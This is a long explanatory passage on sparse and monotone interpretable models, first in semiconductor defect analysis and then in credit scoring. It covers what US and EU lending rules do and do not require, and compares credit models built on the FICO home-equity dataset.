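Senoner and colleagues also tried the lasso on the first chip. It kept only the highly correlated parameter from process 25 and gave every parameter of process 166 a coefficient of zero. An engineer relying on it would have replaced the implantation machine and missed the etching machine, which made a far bigger difference in the experiment. Adding squares and products of parameters to the lasso didn't help. On the second chip, this extended lasso set every coefficient to zero.

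The lasso also predicted yield less accurately than the boosted trees, with an average error of 7.5 points on the test batches compared with 6.2. Always predicting the average yield gave an average error of 9.1 points.

A single decision tree of at most five levels did much better, with an error of 6.7. The difference between its error and that of the boosted trees was small enough to be due to chance. But the tree's splits suggested that QP233 did no harm, while the experiment showed that it was the worse of the two etching machines tested. So a model can be readable and almost as accurate as the best one available, yet still mislead engineers about the source of defects.

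These failures don't rule out sparse models in general. The lasso and the tree used individual parameters, but the faults were in particular machines. A sparse model with one feature per process, recording which machine handled each batch, might have found both faults. The researchers did not report testing one.

With a sparse model, the list of parameters would have been the model itself, so the researchers would not have needed to ask whether SHAP represented the trees fairly. Adding up SHAP values as they did could also favour processes with many parameters, because small chance effects accumulate when their signs are ignored. Process 166 had 173 parameters. The most important contributed 0.53 to its total of 2.30, and the rest came from many smaller amounts.

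Miyaguchi and colleagues raise two further objections to standard SHAP in chip factories. To calculate a SHAP value, the method considers combinations of features that no wafer could have, such as a wafer with a finished pattern that has never been etched. It also compares each wafer with an average over all wafers, regardless of lot. Their alternative adds the measurements in the order in which the factory took them, and fills gaps using wafers that shared a lot. The score for measurement i is

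sᵢ = f(first i measurements known) − f(first i − 1 measurements known)

where f is the predicted chance of a defect. Engineers can plot the running total and look for the point where a wafer's risk jumps. At Albany, Miyaguchi and colleagues applied this to a ridge-penalised logistic regression, which again was not sparse. They did not change the process to test whether the jumps marked real causes.

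At Hitachi ABB, the objections to SHAP mattered less because its explanation only had to suggest two processes, and an experiment then tested them. For this kind of investigation, a plant should care more about the length of the list engineers receive than about the number of features in the model. Sparsity in the model deserves more weight when people rely on each prediction, as an operator would with the spindle tree, or when the plant wants to stop paying for sensors it doesn't need.

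### Correlated sensors and arbitrary choices

The main objection to sparse selection is that which sensors are selected can depend on luck. Suppose a chamber has one temperature sensor near the heater and another near the gas inlet, and their readings have a correlation of 0.98. In March, a defect score has a correlation of 0.50 with the heater sensor and 0.49 with the inlet sensor. With standardized variables and λ = 0.1, the lasso gives the heater sensor a coefficient of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The inlet sensor enters the model only if its remaining association with the defect score is above 0.10. That association is 0.49 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.098, so its coefficient is zero.

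In April, the two correlations swap, so the lasso now keeps the inlet sensor and drops the heater sensor. A change this small can easily happen by chance with a few hundred wafers. The predictions stay almost the same because the two sensors nearly always agree, but the engineer who inspected the heater in March now inspects the gas inlet. The engineer cannot tell from the model's accuracy that the choice between the sensors was nearly arbitrary.

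Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that if two features are identical, there is no right answer about which to keep. They also give a less extreme example with simulated data, where three of seven features directly affect the outcome. A neural additive model using those three had an error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with a feature that influences it, the error rose to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between training runs.

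In a factory, the replacement feature might be a valve setting and the original the pressure it controls. The engineer may prefer the model with the valve setting, since that is what they can adjust, but they would need to know that both models exist.

One remedy is stability selection. The analyst runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only the sensors that the lasso selects in at least, say, 80% of the runs. This removes many chance findings, but it can also drop both temperature sensors even though temperature matters, because the lasso may select each one in only about half of the runs.

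Grouping the sensors avoids this. The analyst can average the two temperatures, or use a version of the lasso that keeps or drops whole groups, with the penalty

λ Σ_g √p_g × √(sum of squared coefficients in group g)

where p_g is the number of sensors in the group. The engineer then learns that chamber temperature matters, without a false choice between two sensors. Senoner and colleagues did something similar after training when they added up importance by process. Their ranking of processes was stable. When they replaced the boosted trees with a random forest, another method that combines many trees, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and the same two processes and machines came out on top. Grouping is less help when the correlated sensors belong to different processes.

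A third approach is to look at many models that predict almost equally well. Zhong and colleagues approximate the set of all sparse additive models whose loss is below a chosen limit, then calculate each feature's lowest and highest importance within this set. A feature matters in every good model if its minimum is high, and in none if its maximum is low. Each of the two temperature sensors would probably have a minimum near zero and a high maximum, so the engineer could neither rely on one of them nor rule it out. Zhang and colleagues also recommend showing experts several models, though they accept that one stable model may be enough if the aim is only to automate a decision. The drawback is that the engineer has more to read, which sparsity was meant to prevent.

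None of these remedies can prove that a sensor on the list is connected to the cause. Senoner and colleagues say their own method can't either, because it finds associations, and they treat an experiment as essential. They also note that no analysis of past data can find a cause that has never varied. If an oven has always run too hot by the same amount, its temperature can't explain why some batches are worse than others.

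### Settings with an optimum in the middle

Monotone effects deserve less weight here than in lending, because many process settings, such as oven temperature, work best in the middle of their range. Etching for too short a time leaves material behind, and etching for too long damages the layer underneath. Suppose the yield is 80 after 50 seconds, 90 after 60 and 80 after 70. A model whose predicted yield cannot fall as time increases fits these points best by predicting 80, 85 and 85. It underestimates the yield at the best setting and doesn't show that 70 seconds is too long.

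A linear model does even worse on this example because the best straight line through the three points is flat. The lasso would therefore drop etching time at any value of λ, even though time explains all of the variation. The score used by Espinel-Ríos and Duan has the same weakness, as they acknowledge, because a rank correlation detects only effects that run mostly in one direction. A short list from either method may therefore leave out the settings that engineers most need to adjust. A sparse additive model or a tree can represent effects that change direction.

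If engineers know the best setting, they can replace the time with its distance from 60 seconds. Yield should never improve as that distance grows, so a monotone constraint makes sense for the new feature. But this builds the 60-second target into the model, and that target may be wrong or may change when another setting does.

Some features in a chip factory do have effects with a known direction. More particles or scratches on a wafer should never raise the predicted yield, and a constraint on those counts could prevent a model from learning a chance pattern. Whether a constraint is suitable also depends on what the model predicts. A longer deposition step makes a film thicker, so a monotone constraint on deposition time suits a model of thickness, but not a model of whether the chip works, because a film can be too thick or too thin.

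## What lending law requires of a credit model

None of the main US federal rules on credit models requires every feature to have a monotone effect, although people who build these models often say that regulation does. Only the rule on age comes close, and it covers just that one feature. The law does require lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, and those reasons can be embarrassing if the model's effects change direction.

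Statutes and regulations bind lenders, and supervisory guidance describes what examiners will look for at banks. Much of the case for monotone effects rests on custom, meaning what lenders do for their own reasons, rather than on law or guidance.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account, it must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them.

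Congress added this duty in 1976. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two purposes behind it. Lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know where they fell short can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

The reasons must be specific. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. The official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but the interpretation says that more than four are unlikely to help.

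Another comment weakens the claim that the law requires monotone effects, because it says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short, so the lender need not disclose the direction of the effect.

For scoring systems, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both calculate a shortfall for each factor:

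shortfall = average points for the factor in a comparison group − the applicant's points for it

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The comparison group can be either applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

A lender can lawfully compare an applicant with those who barely passed or with all applicants, and the choice can change which reason the notice lists first. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment record and 15 for length of credit history. If applicants who barely passed average 38 and 25, the shortfalls are 8 and 10, so length of history comes first. If all applicants average 42 and 24, the shortfalls are 12 and 9, so payment record comes first.

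These methods require each factor to have its own points, as in a scorecard or another additive model. Boosted trees don't assign points to factors, so a lender using them must first calculate a similar value for each factor, usually with a post-hoc explanation method.

The duty does little to favour sparse models, because the notice is short however many features the model has. But a short notice can explain a large model's decision poorly. If an applicant falls 28 points short and the shortfall is spread evenly over 40 factors, four reasons account for only 2.8 points. If it were spread evenly over eight factors, four reasons would account for 14.

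A model can also be too sparse to give a useful reason, as might happen when a lender uses little more than a credit score bought from another company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires the lender to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. Under the CFPB interpretation, listing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

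The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the proper use of sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the duty, which remains in the regulation and its official comments, so their withdrawal does not help a lender whose model is too complicated to yield accurate reasons.

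### A true reason can be absurd

A hypothetical scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100. One factor is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The training data led the model to give 10 points for a share below 5%, 40 points for 5% to 20%, 30 points for 20% to 35%, and 5 points for anything higher. The points rise and then fall as the share grows, so the effect isn't monotone.

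An applicant who spends 2% of their income on debt gets the following points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 10 | 33 | 23 |
| Total | 73 | 101 | 28 |

The lender refuses the application mainly because the applicant has too little debt. The notice only has to name the factor, so the applicant will probably assume that they have too much. If they pay off what they owe, they stay in the lowest band and the lender refuses them again. They would pass if they borrowed until payments reached 10% of their income, which would bring their score to 38 + 25 + 40 = 103.

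Regulation B does not forbid this scorecard. Its official interpretation requires the lender to disclose the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. The lender therefore may not replace the debt factor with a more sensible-sounding one, and must either disclose the absurd reason or change the model.

A monotone constraint would force the model to give the lowest band at least as many points as the next one. If the retrained model gave both bands 38 points and changed nothing else, the applicant would score 101 and get the loan.

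However, the original effect may have been real. People with almost no debt may default more often because many of them have never had to manage repayments. In that case, the constraint hides a risk that the lender still bears. It might be better to add a feature for credit experience. "Limited experience with credit" is a reason an applicant can understand, and the effect of debt might then be monotone without a constraint.

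### The age rule

Age is the clearest case of a direct legal limit on the sign of an effect. The act, as published by GovInfo, allows a statistically sound scoring system to consider age, but an elderly applicant's age may not receive a negative value. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* explain how this works for applicants aged 62 or over. If the system gives points for age, they must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. In symbols,

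points(a) ≥ points(b) for every age a of 62 or over and every age b under 62

The rule is almost as old as the duty to give reasons. In a proposal to implement the amended act, the Federal Reserve (1976) used the example of a lender that gives its highest age score to people between 55 and 60. The lender would have to give a 65-year-old at least the same score.

This is different from a monotone constraint, as four possible scorecards show:

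| Under 30 | 30 to 44 | 45 to 61 | 62 and over | Monotone? | Meets the age rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | Yes, rising | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | No | No |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes, falling | No |

An effect that never falls with age always satisfies the rule, so constraining the model in that direction is a convenient way to comply. It is not the only way, since the second scorecard is lawful without being monotone. But requiring only that the effect be monotone is not enough, because the fourth scorecard meets that requirement and is unlawful. A lender that wants to be safe has to require that the effect never falls with age, or leave age out of the model.

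The rule is easy to check in an additive model, where age has a single curve. Boosted trees might add points for older applicants on average but subtract points for older applicants with low incomes. A plot of the average effect would not show this. A monotone constraint on age would prevent it, because the constraint holds whatever the values of the other features.

Splitting the model by age doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, and the CFPB doesn't count the second as scoring age. But if the card for elderly applicants covers a narrower age range, the system does score age, and the lender must ensure it doesn't disadvantage them as a class.

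Regulation B also forbids lenders from penalizing applicants because their only earned income comes from a part-time job. More often, the regulation keeps a feature out of the model altogether, such as race, religion, national origin, sex or, for consumer credit, whether the applicant has a telephone listing. A model can obey these bans and still use hundreds of other features.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

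According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 eliminated the regulation's "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The amended regulation covers neutral criteria only when they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and were designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis.

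The old test gave lenders an incentive to make sure they could justify each feature, which is easier with ten features than with 300. The amendment weakens that incentive, at least under this regulation. It may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the amendment left the duty to give reasons in place.

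State law may give banks a stronger reason to use sparse models. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. With a sparse model, applicants would have fewer entries to check and banks would have fewer to correct.

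### What bank supervisors expect

Model-risk guidance is the other likely origin of the claim about monotone effects. From 2011 until April 2026, the main document was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. In it, the agencies told banks to check a model's "conceptual soundness" by reviewing the quality of its design and the evidence for its methods and chosen variables. The OCC's handbook included a booklet to help examiners apply the guidance.

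A reviewer who saw predicted risk fall after a missed payment could reasonably question whether the model was conceptually sound. This result warranted investigation but was not prohibited, because the bank could answer with evidence for the effect.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April, so any bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 as the reason for a monotone constraint is out of date. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adopted the same guidance and rescinded the handbook booklet and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old documents, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

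The new guidance keeps the idea of conceptual soundness, under which validators should assess and document the model's design, including its main assumptions, data and underlying judgments. According to the guidance, evaluating the theory behind a model's construction may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical in others. The passage on conceptual soundness doesn't mention the direction of effects or the number of features.

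Other parts of the guidance relate loosely to both properties. It treats complexity as a source of risk, along with the number of assumptions and the quality of the inputs. A bank should therefore expect to test a larger, more complicated model more, and this is a modest argument for a simpler one. The guidance also notes that business managers may question a model's methods when its results are unexpected, as a reversed effect often would be.

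The guidance is also weaker than a rule. It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI but covers conventional statistical models and other machine learning, so boosted trees for credit scoring are within its scope.

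The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" means the technologies usually called artificial intelligence, and that the framework covers credit decisions. Examiners may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it does not create a duty to use monotone models.

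Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with non-binding guidance of this kind. A bank might therefore choose a monotone model, expecting fewer questions from its examiner. That is a sensible commercial reason, but the bank should describe it as commercial.

### Conflicting tests of an accurate reason

Regulation B requires accurate reasons, but there is more than one way to test a reason's accuracy. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published measures of faithfulness, by which they mean how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour in a particular case.

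Two of those measures are simple enough to apply to an adverse action notice. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted risk falls when the named factors change to the values of a reference applicant. A larger fall is better because it means the prediction depended on those factors. Sufficiency is how far the predicted risk falls when the named factors stay the same and everything else changes. Here a smaller fall is better because it means the named factors were enough to produce the prediction. A third measure, infidelity, tests how well the numbers an explanation assigns to the features predict changes in the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

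They then study a method for writing notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The method has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference applicant.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors, using a version of SHAP called Baseline Shapley.
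4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The third step is to change the factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, record how much each change adds to the predicted risk, and average each factor's amount over every possible order.

In Shanklin and colleagues' example, late payments add 3 to an applicant's log-odds of default, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4, but only when they occur together. When the factors are changed one at a time, whichever of these two changes second is assigned the whole 4. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries.

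But correcting credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The same numbers show how the tests conflict. The table compares that notice with one that names credit use and late payments. The full prediction is 9.5 above the reference applicant's.

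| Factors named | Total Baseline Shapley share | Fall when the named factors change | Fall when everything else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit use, late payments | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The second notice is better by comprehensiveness, because 7 is more than 5.5. The first is better by sufficiency, because 4 is less than 6.5, and also by baseline Shapley.

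Naming the factors that would help most if corrected one at a time also fails in some cases. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would be named. They conclude that the law and its purposes don't yet settle how to treat joint effects.

There is more guidance on the choice of reference applicant. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold, since a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The first of the CFPB's two methods also uses applicants who barely passed. The Wells Fargo method would allow such a reference.

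Neither sparsity nor monotone effects would have prevented the conflict over joint effects. The example has only four factors, and making any of them worse never lowers the predicted risk. The property that would help is additivity. In an additive model, with scores on the log-odds scale, changing a set of named factors to the reference values lowers the score by

Σⱼ (fⱼ(applicant) − fⱼ(reference)), summed over the named factors

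If changing one factor to its reference value lowers an additive model's score by some amount, changing all the other factors instead leaves the score above the reference score by the same amount. The lender would therefore send the same notice whether it ranked factors by comprehensiveness, sufficiency or Baseline Shapley. It would still have to choose a reference applicant, but it could show why the named factors came first without deciding how to divide a joint effect. To give accurate reasons, a lender should give additivity more weight than the usual emphasis on monotone effects suggests.

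### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. Applicants significantly harmed by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules don't require monotone effects or limit the number of features.

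The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Lenders should confirm the outcome of that proposal before relying on either date.

Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. The court said that a complex formula would not meet this requirement, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

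That kind of answer reveals the direction of an effect, which a US notice can leave out. The lender with the three-factor scorecard would have to tell its applicant that higher debt payments would have led to approval. The ruling doesn't forbid such a model, but it makes this counterintuitive effect harder to hide. Sparsity also helps, since the lender has fewer effects to explain.

The European rules come closest to calling for both sparsity and monotone effects, but for a different kind of model, the kind banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against their loans. The European Banking Authority recommends that banks using machine learning in these models check that the relationship between each input and the estimate is plausible and intuitive. It also advises against unnecessary complexity, including an excessive number of inputs. A plausible relationship will often be monotone,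 but a bank could defend one that changes direction if it had a good economic explanation.

### Implications for monotone effects and sparsity

| Rule | Monotone effects | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to give reasons | No requirement, but a reversal can produce an absurd reason that the lender must disclose | Limits the useful length of the notice, not the model |
| US age rule | Limits how the model scores age from 62 | No effect |
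| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | No requirement; surprising effects may prompt questions | Mild preference for less complexity |
| Colorado law from 2027 | No stated requirement | Fewer features mean less data to show and correct |
| EU AI Act and C-203/22 | No requirement, but an explanation may reveal an odd direction | Fewer features are easier to explain |
| European recommendations on capital models | Plausible relationships, usually with a consistent direction | Advice against too many inputs |

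A lender can still require monotone effects, but apart from the age rule, this is its own policy, so it has to choose which features to constrain and be able to explain each choice. Saying that the regulator requires it would be a weak reason to constrain the effect of debt, and would not justify constraining all 80 columns in the bank's table.

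## Credit models built on the FICO home-equity data

Lenders usually keep their credit models secret, so research on interpretable credit models relies heavily on a few public datasets. FICO released one in 2018 for its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO asked entrants to predict which borrowers would fall far behind on payments, explain the predictions, and give several features monotone effects.

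One successful entry used three features and another used all 23. Comparing them gives the most direct evidence that a credit model can be too sparse.

### The data and the contest

The data describe 10,459 homeowners who applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their home. The features come from credit bureau records and include the average age of the applicant's accounts, the share of accounts with no late payments, and the "external risk estimate", a score that combines several markers of risk. A borrower counts as bad if they were at least 90 days late in the two years after opening the account. About half of the borrowers were bad, which suggests that FICO picked a risky group. Results on these data may therefore not carry over to ordinary applicants.

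The contest's organisers and FICO judged the entries separately. The organisers gave their judges partial explanations for four borrowers and asked them to work out what each model would predict, without using any of the entrants' visual tools. Working out predictions by hand naturally favours a short model. FICO did not tell entrants how it judged them. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) reports that the three-feature model won the challenge. A group from Duke and four other universities came first in FICO's evaluation with the 23-feature model.

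### The two-layer additive risk model

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Duke group's model, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes it in more detail.

The model first turns each feature into a series of steps. A higher external risk estimate means a safer borrower, so the model adds points each time the estimate falls below a threshold:

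f(x) = β₁[x < 64] + β₂[x < 71] + β₃[x < 76] + β₄[x < 81] + β₀

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. Training does not allow β₁ to β₄ to be negative. As the estimate falls, it passes more thresholds, and each one can only add points, so the effect is monotone. β₀ can be negative because it applies to everyone whose estimate is on file.

The trained values of β₁ to β₄ are 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768, and β₀ is −1.094. An estimate of 61 is below all four thresholds, so an applicant with that estimate gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points.

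The next step groups related features into subscales, each of which is a small logistic regression with its own predicted risk:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + points))

The external risk estimate is the only feature in its subscale. The Duke group gives a risk of 81.9% for an applicant with 1.799 points, which implies that b is about −0.29. The other risks in this table follow from the same value.

| External risk estimate | Points | Risk predicted by the subscale |
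|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 | 82% |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 | 67% |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 | 49% |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

The model has ten subscales with one to four features each. For example, one covers the length of the credit history, using the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average age. The last step combines the ten risks:

final risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b′ + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀))

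The α values can't be negative either. If a constrained feature gets worse, the risk from its subscale can't fall, so the final risk can't fall.

The constraint does not cover missing values, which have their own points. An applicant with no bureau record gets 1.094 points on the external risk estimate, slightly more than someone with an estimate of 64 to 70. The constraint also does not apply to features with no expected direction, so their points can rise and fall from one interval to the next.

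The group explains a refusal by naming the two largest factors in each of the two subscales that add most to the final score. One demonstration applicant had a predicted risk of 95.2%, mainly because of late payments and a short credit history. The four factors named for this applicant included both "average months in file is 48 or less" and "average months in file is 69 or less", which an applicant would see as one reason. A lender would need to merge such duplicates before sending a notice.

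The model is additive across subscales, but the S-shaped curve inside each subscale makes a feature's effect depend on the other features there. The group also tested a single-layer version, which puts all the steps into one logistic regression. This version is fully additive and performed almost identically. The group prefers two layers because people can read each subscale as a small model, but a lender that mainly wants unambiguous reasons for refusal might do better with the single-layer version.

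### Accuracy against black-box models

The Duke group split the data into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive risk model | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression on the steps | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost on the steps | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network on the steps | 73.1% | 0.800 |
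| XGBoost on the original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Random forest on the steps | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Short Boolean rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The top five models are too close to rank with any confidence, since each model's AUC varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test parts. But the readable models clearly performed no worse on these data. The steps seem to account for much of this performance, because adding them to XGBoost also raised its AUC from 0.782 to 0.800.

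Later tests were a little less favourable to the single-layer and two-layer models. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) compared untuned versions of the same kinds of model on a range of public credit and bankruptcy datasets. XGBoost's AUC was typically about 0.011 higher than the single-layer model's and 0.017 higher than the two-layer model's. The Duke comparison also predates the tabular foundation models that ranked borrowers best in 2026.

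### A model with three features

The short entry came from a method that Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, developed at IBM. It learns a few rules, each of which is a list of conditions, and predicts that an applicant will repay if they meet every condition in at least one rule. The user sets a limit on

complexity = number of rules + total number of conditions

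and the method looks for the rules within that limit that make the fewest errors. A good borrower whom every rule misses counts as one error, and a bad borrower counts once for each rule they satisfy.

The model for the FICO data has two rules, with a complexity of 2 + 6 = 8:

| | Satisfactory accounts | External risk estimate | Balance on revolving credit, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
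| Rule A | 23 or more | 70 or more | 63% or less |
| Rule B | 22 or fewer | 76 or more | 78% or less |

In Lawless and colleagues' own tests, the method averaged 71.7% accuracy on these data, compared with 73.1% for a random forest. A person can apply the two rules in a few seconds.

But these rules are not monotone, although the Duke group's comparison lists the method as monotone. An applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of 77 and a balance at 70% of the limit meets rule B. With one more satisfactory account, they would no longer meet rule B, and their balance is too high for rule A, so the lender would refuse them.

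The Duke group also objected that the rules leave out late payments, the age of accounts and how often the applicant opens new ones, and that applicants may be concerned if a lender ignores most of their credit history. The group cites earlier writing on people's dislike of overly simple models, but it did not survey applicants. The rules probably do reflect late payments indirectly, through the external risk estimate, but a refused applicant would learn only that a score was too low.

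The other objection is that lenders want a probability, while the rules give only a yes or no. The Duke group cites the AUC of 0.621 as evidence of the harm, but that figure looks too low. A yes-or-no model's AUC is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters that it classifies correctly. When the two groups are about equal in size, this has to be close to the accuracy, which was 71.1%. Even an AUC of 0.71 would be well below 0.80, so the objection holds, but the loss is probably about half as large as it appears.

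The group instead keeps all the features in the model and shortens the explanation of each case. For each applicant, it searches for a rule that also holds for every past case that meets the same conditions. For example, the model predicted high risk for all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and a revolving balance of at least 73% of the limit. These rules use about three features on average. Allowing up to two more features raised the average to 4.4 but cut the share of rules based on fewer than ten people from 4.7% to 0.2%. The rules describe patterns in past predictions, not the model's calculation, so a new applicant could meet the conditions and still get a different prediction.

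### Sparse models and rare groups

Sparsity can also make a model less accurate for small groups. A feature that improves predictions for only a few people barely changes the overall error, so a method designed to use few features tends to drop it. In lending, rent payments might add little to predictions for most applicants but improve them a lot for those who have never had a credit card.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested this with two versions of an additive model built from small trees. The denser version trains on each feature in turn, while the sparser one trains at each step on the feature that reduces the error most. They used records of Florida defendants to predict reoffending and US census data to predict high income. The table shows how prediction loss, a measure of error, changed with the sparser version.

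| Data | Group | People | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% |
| | White | 2,103 | 0.0% |
| | Asian | 31 | +6.5% |
| | Native American | 11 | −2.3% |
| Income | Everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% |
| | White | 27,816 | +5.2% |
| | Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% |
| | Other | 271 | +19.1% |

Groups of 31 and 11 people are too small to prove much, and neither dataset concerns loans. The income results are more convincing. The problem would not have shown up in overall accuracy, because the AUCs of the two versions differed by only 0.002 on each dataset. Chang and colleagues also found that the sparser model showed almost no effect of race or sex. That could mislead someone checking for bias, since other features may carry the same information.

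Short rules can fail in a similar way. Lawless and colleagues trained two rule sets on the reoffending data, and neither predicted that any Black woman would reoffend. Black women who reoffended made up 3% of the data, so missing all of them lowered accuracy only slightly.

### The case for short scorecards

Short models still have advantages for a lender. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) used the IBM method to learn two approval rules from the FICO data, which left only seven possible explanations for a refusal. A compliance team could read all seven before the lender used the model, but nobody could read every combination of 23 features.

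A short model can also include a fairness constraint. On the reoffending data, adding one cut the gap between two groups' false alarm rates from 22 percentage points to 3.4 and lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 65.1%. But the constraint requires knowing who belongs to each group, and the Duke group notes that credit agencies lack reliable data on most protected characteristics.

Short rules can also change when the training data changes slightly, a weakness their designers acknowledge. An applicant might then get a different reason for refusal after a routine update.

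Most of these objections apply much more to a model with three features than to one with ten. A scorecard could take one feature from each of the Duke model's ten subscales. It would cover every part of the credit history and still fit on a page, but none of these studies tested such a scorecard. A lender that gives weight to sparsity should at least also list the kinds of information that every acceptable model must use.

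### Monotone effects can still be in the wrong order

A credit model can have only monotone effects and still give unreasonable results. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the risk score for each payment missed more than two years ago and 0.3 for each one missed since. Both effects correctly raise the score, but older missed payments count for more than recent ones. Someone who has paid on time for the last two years would therefore be rated riskier than an otherwise identical borrower who missed the same number of payments during those two years.

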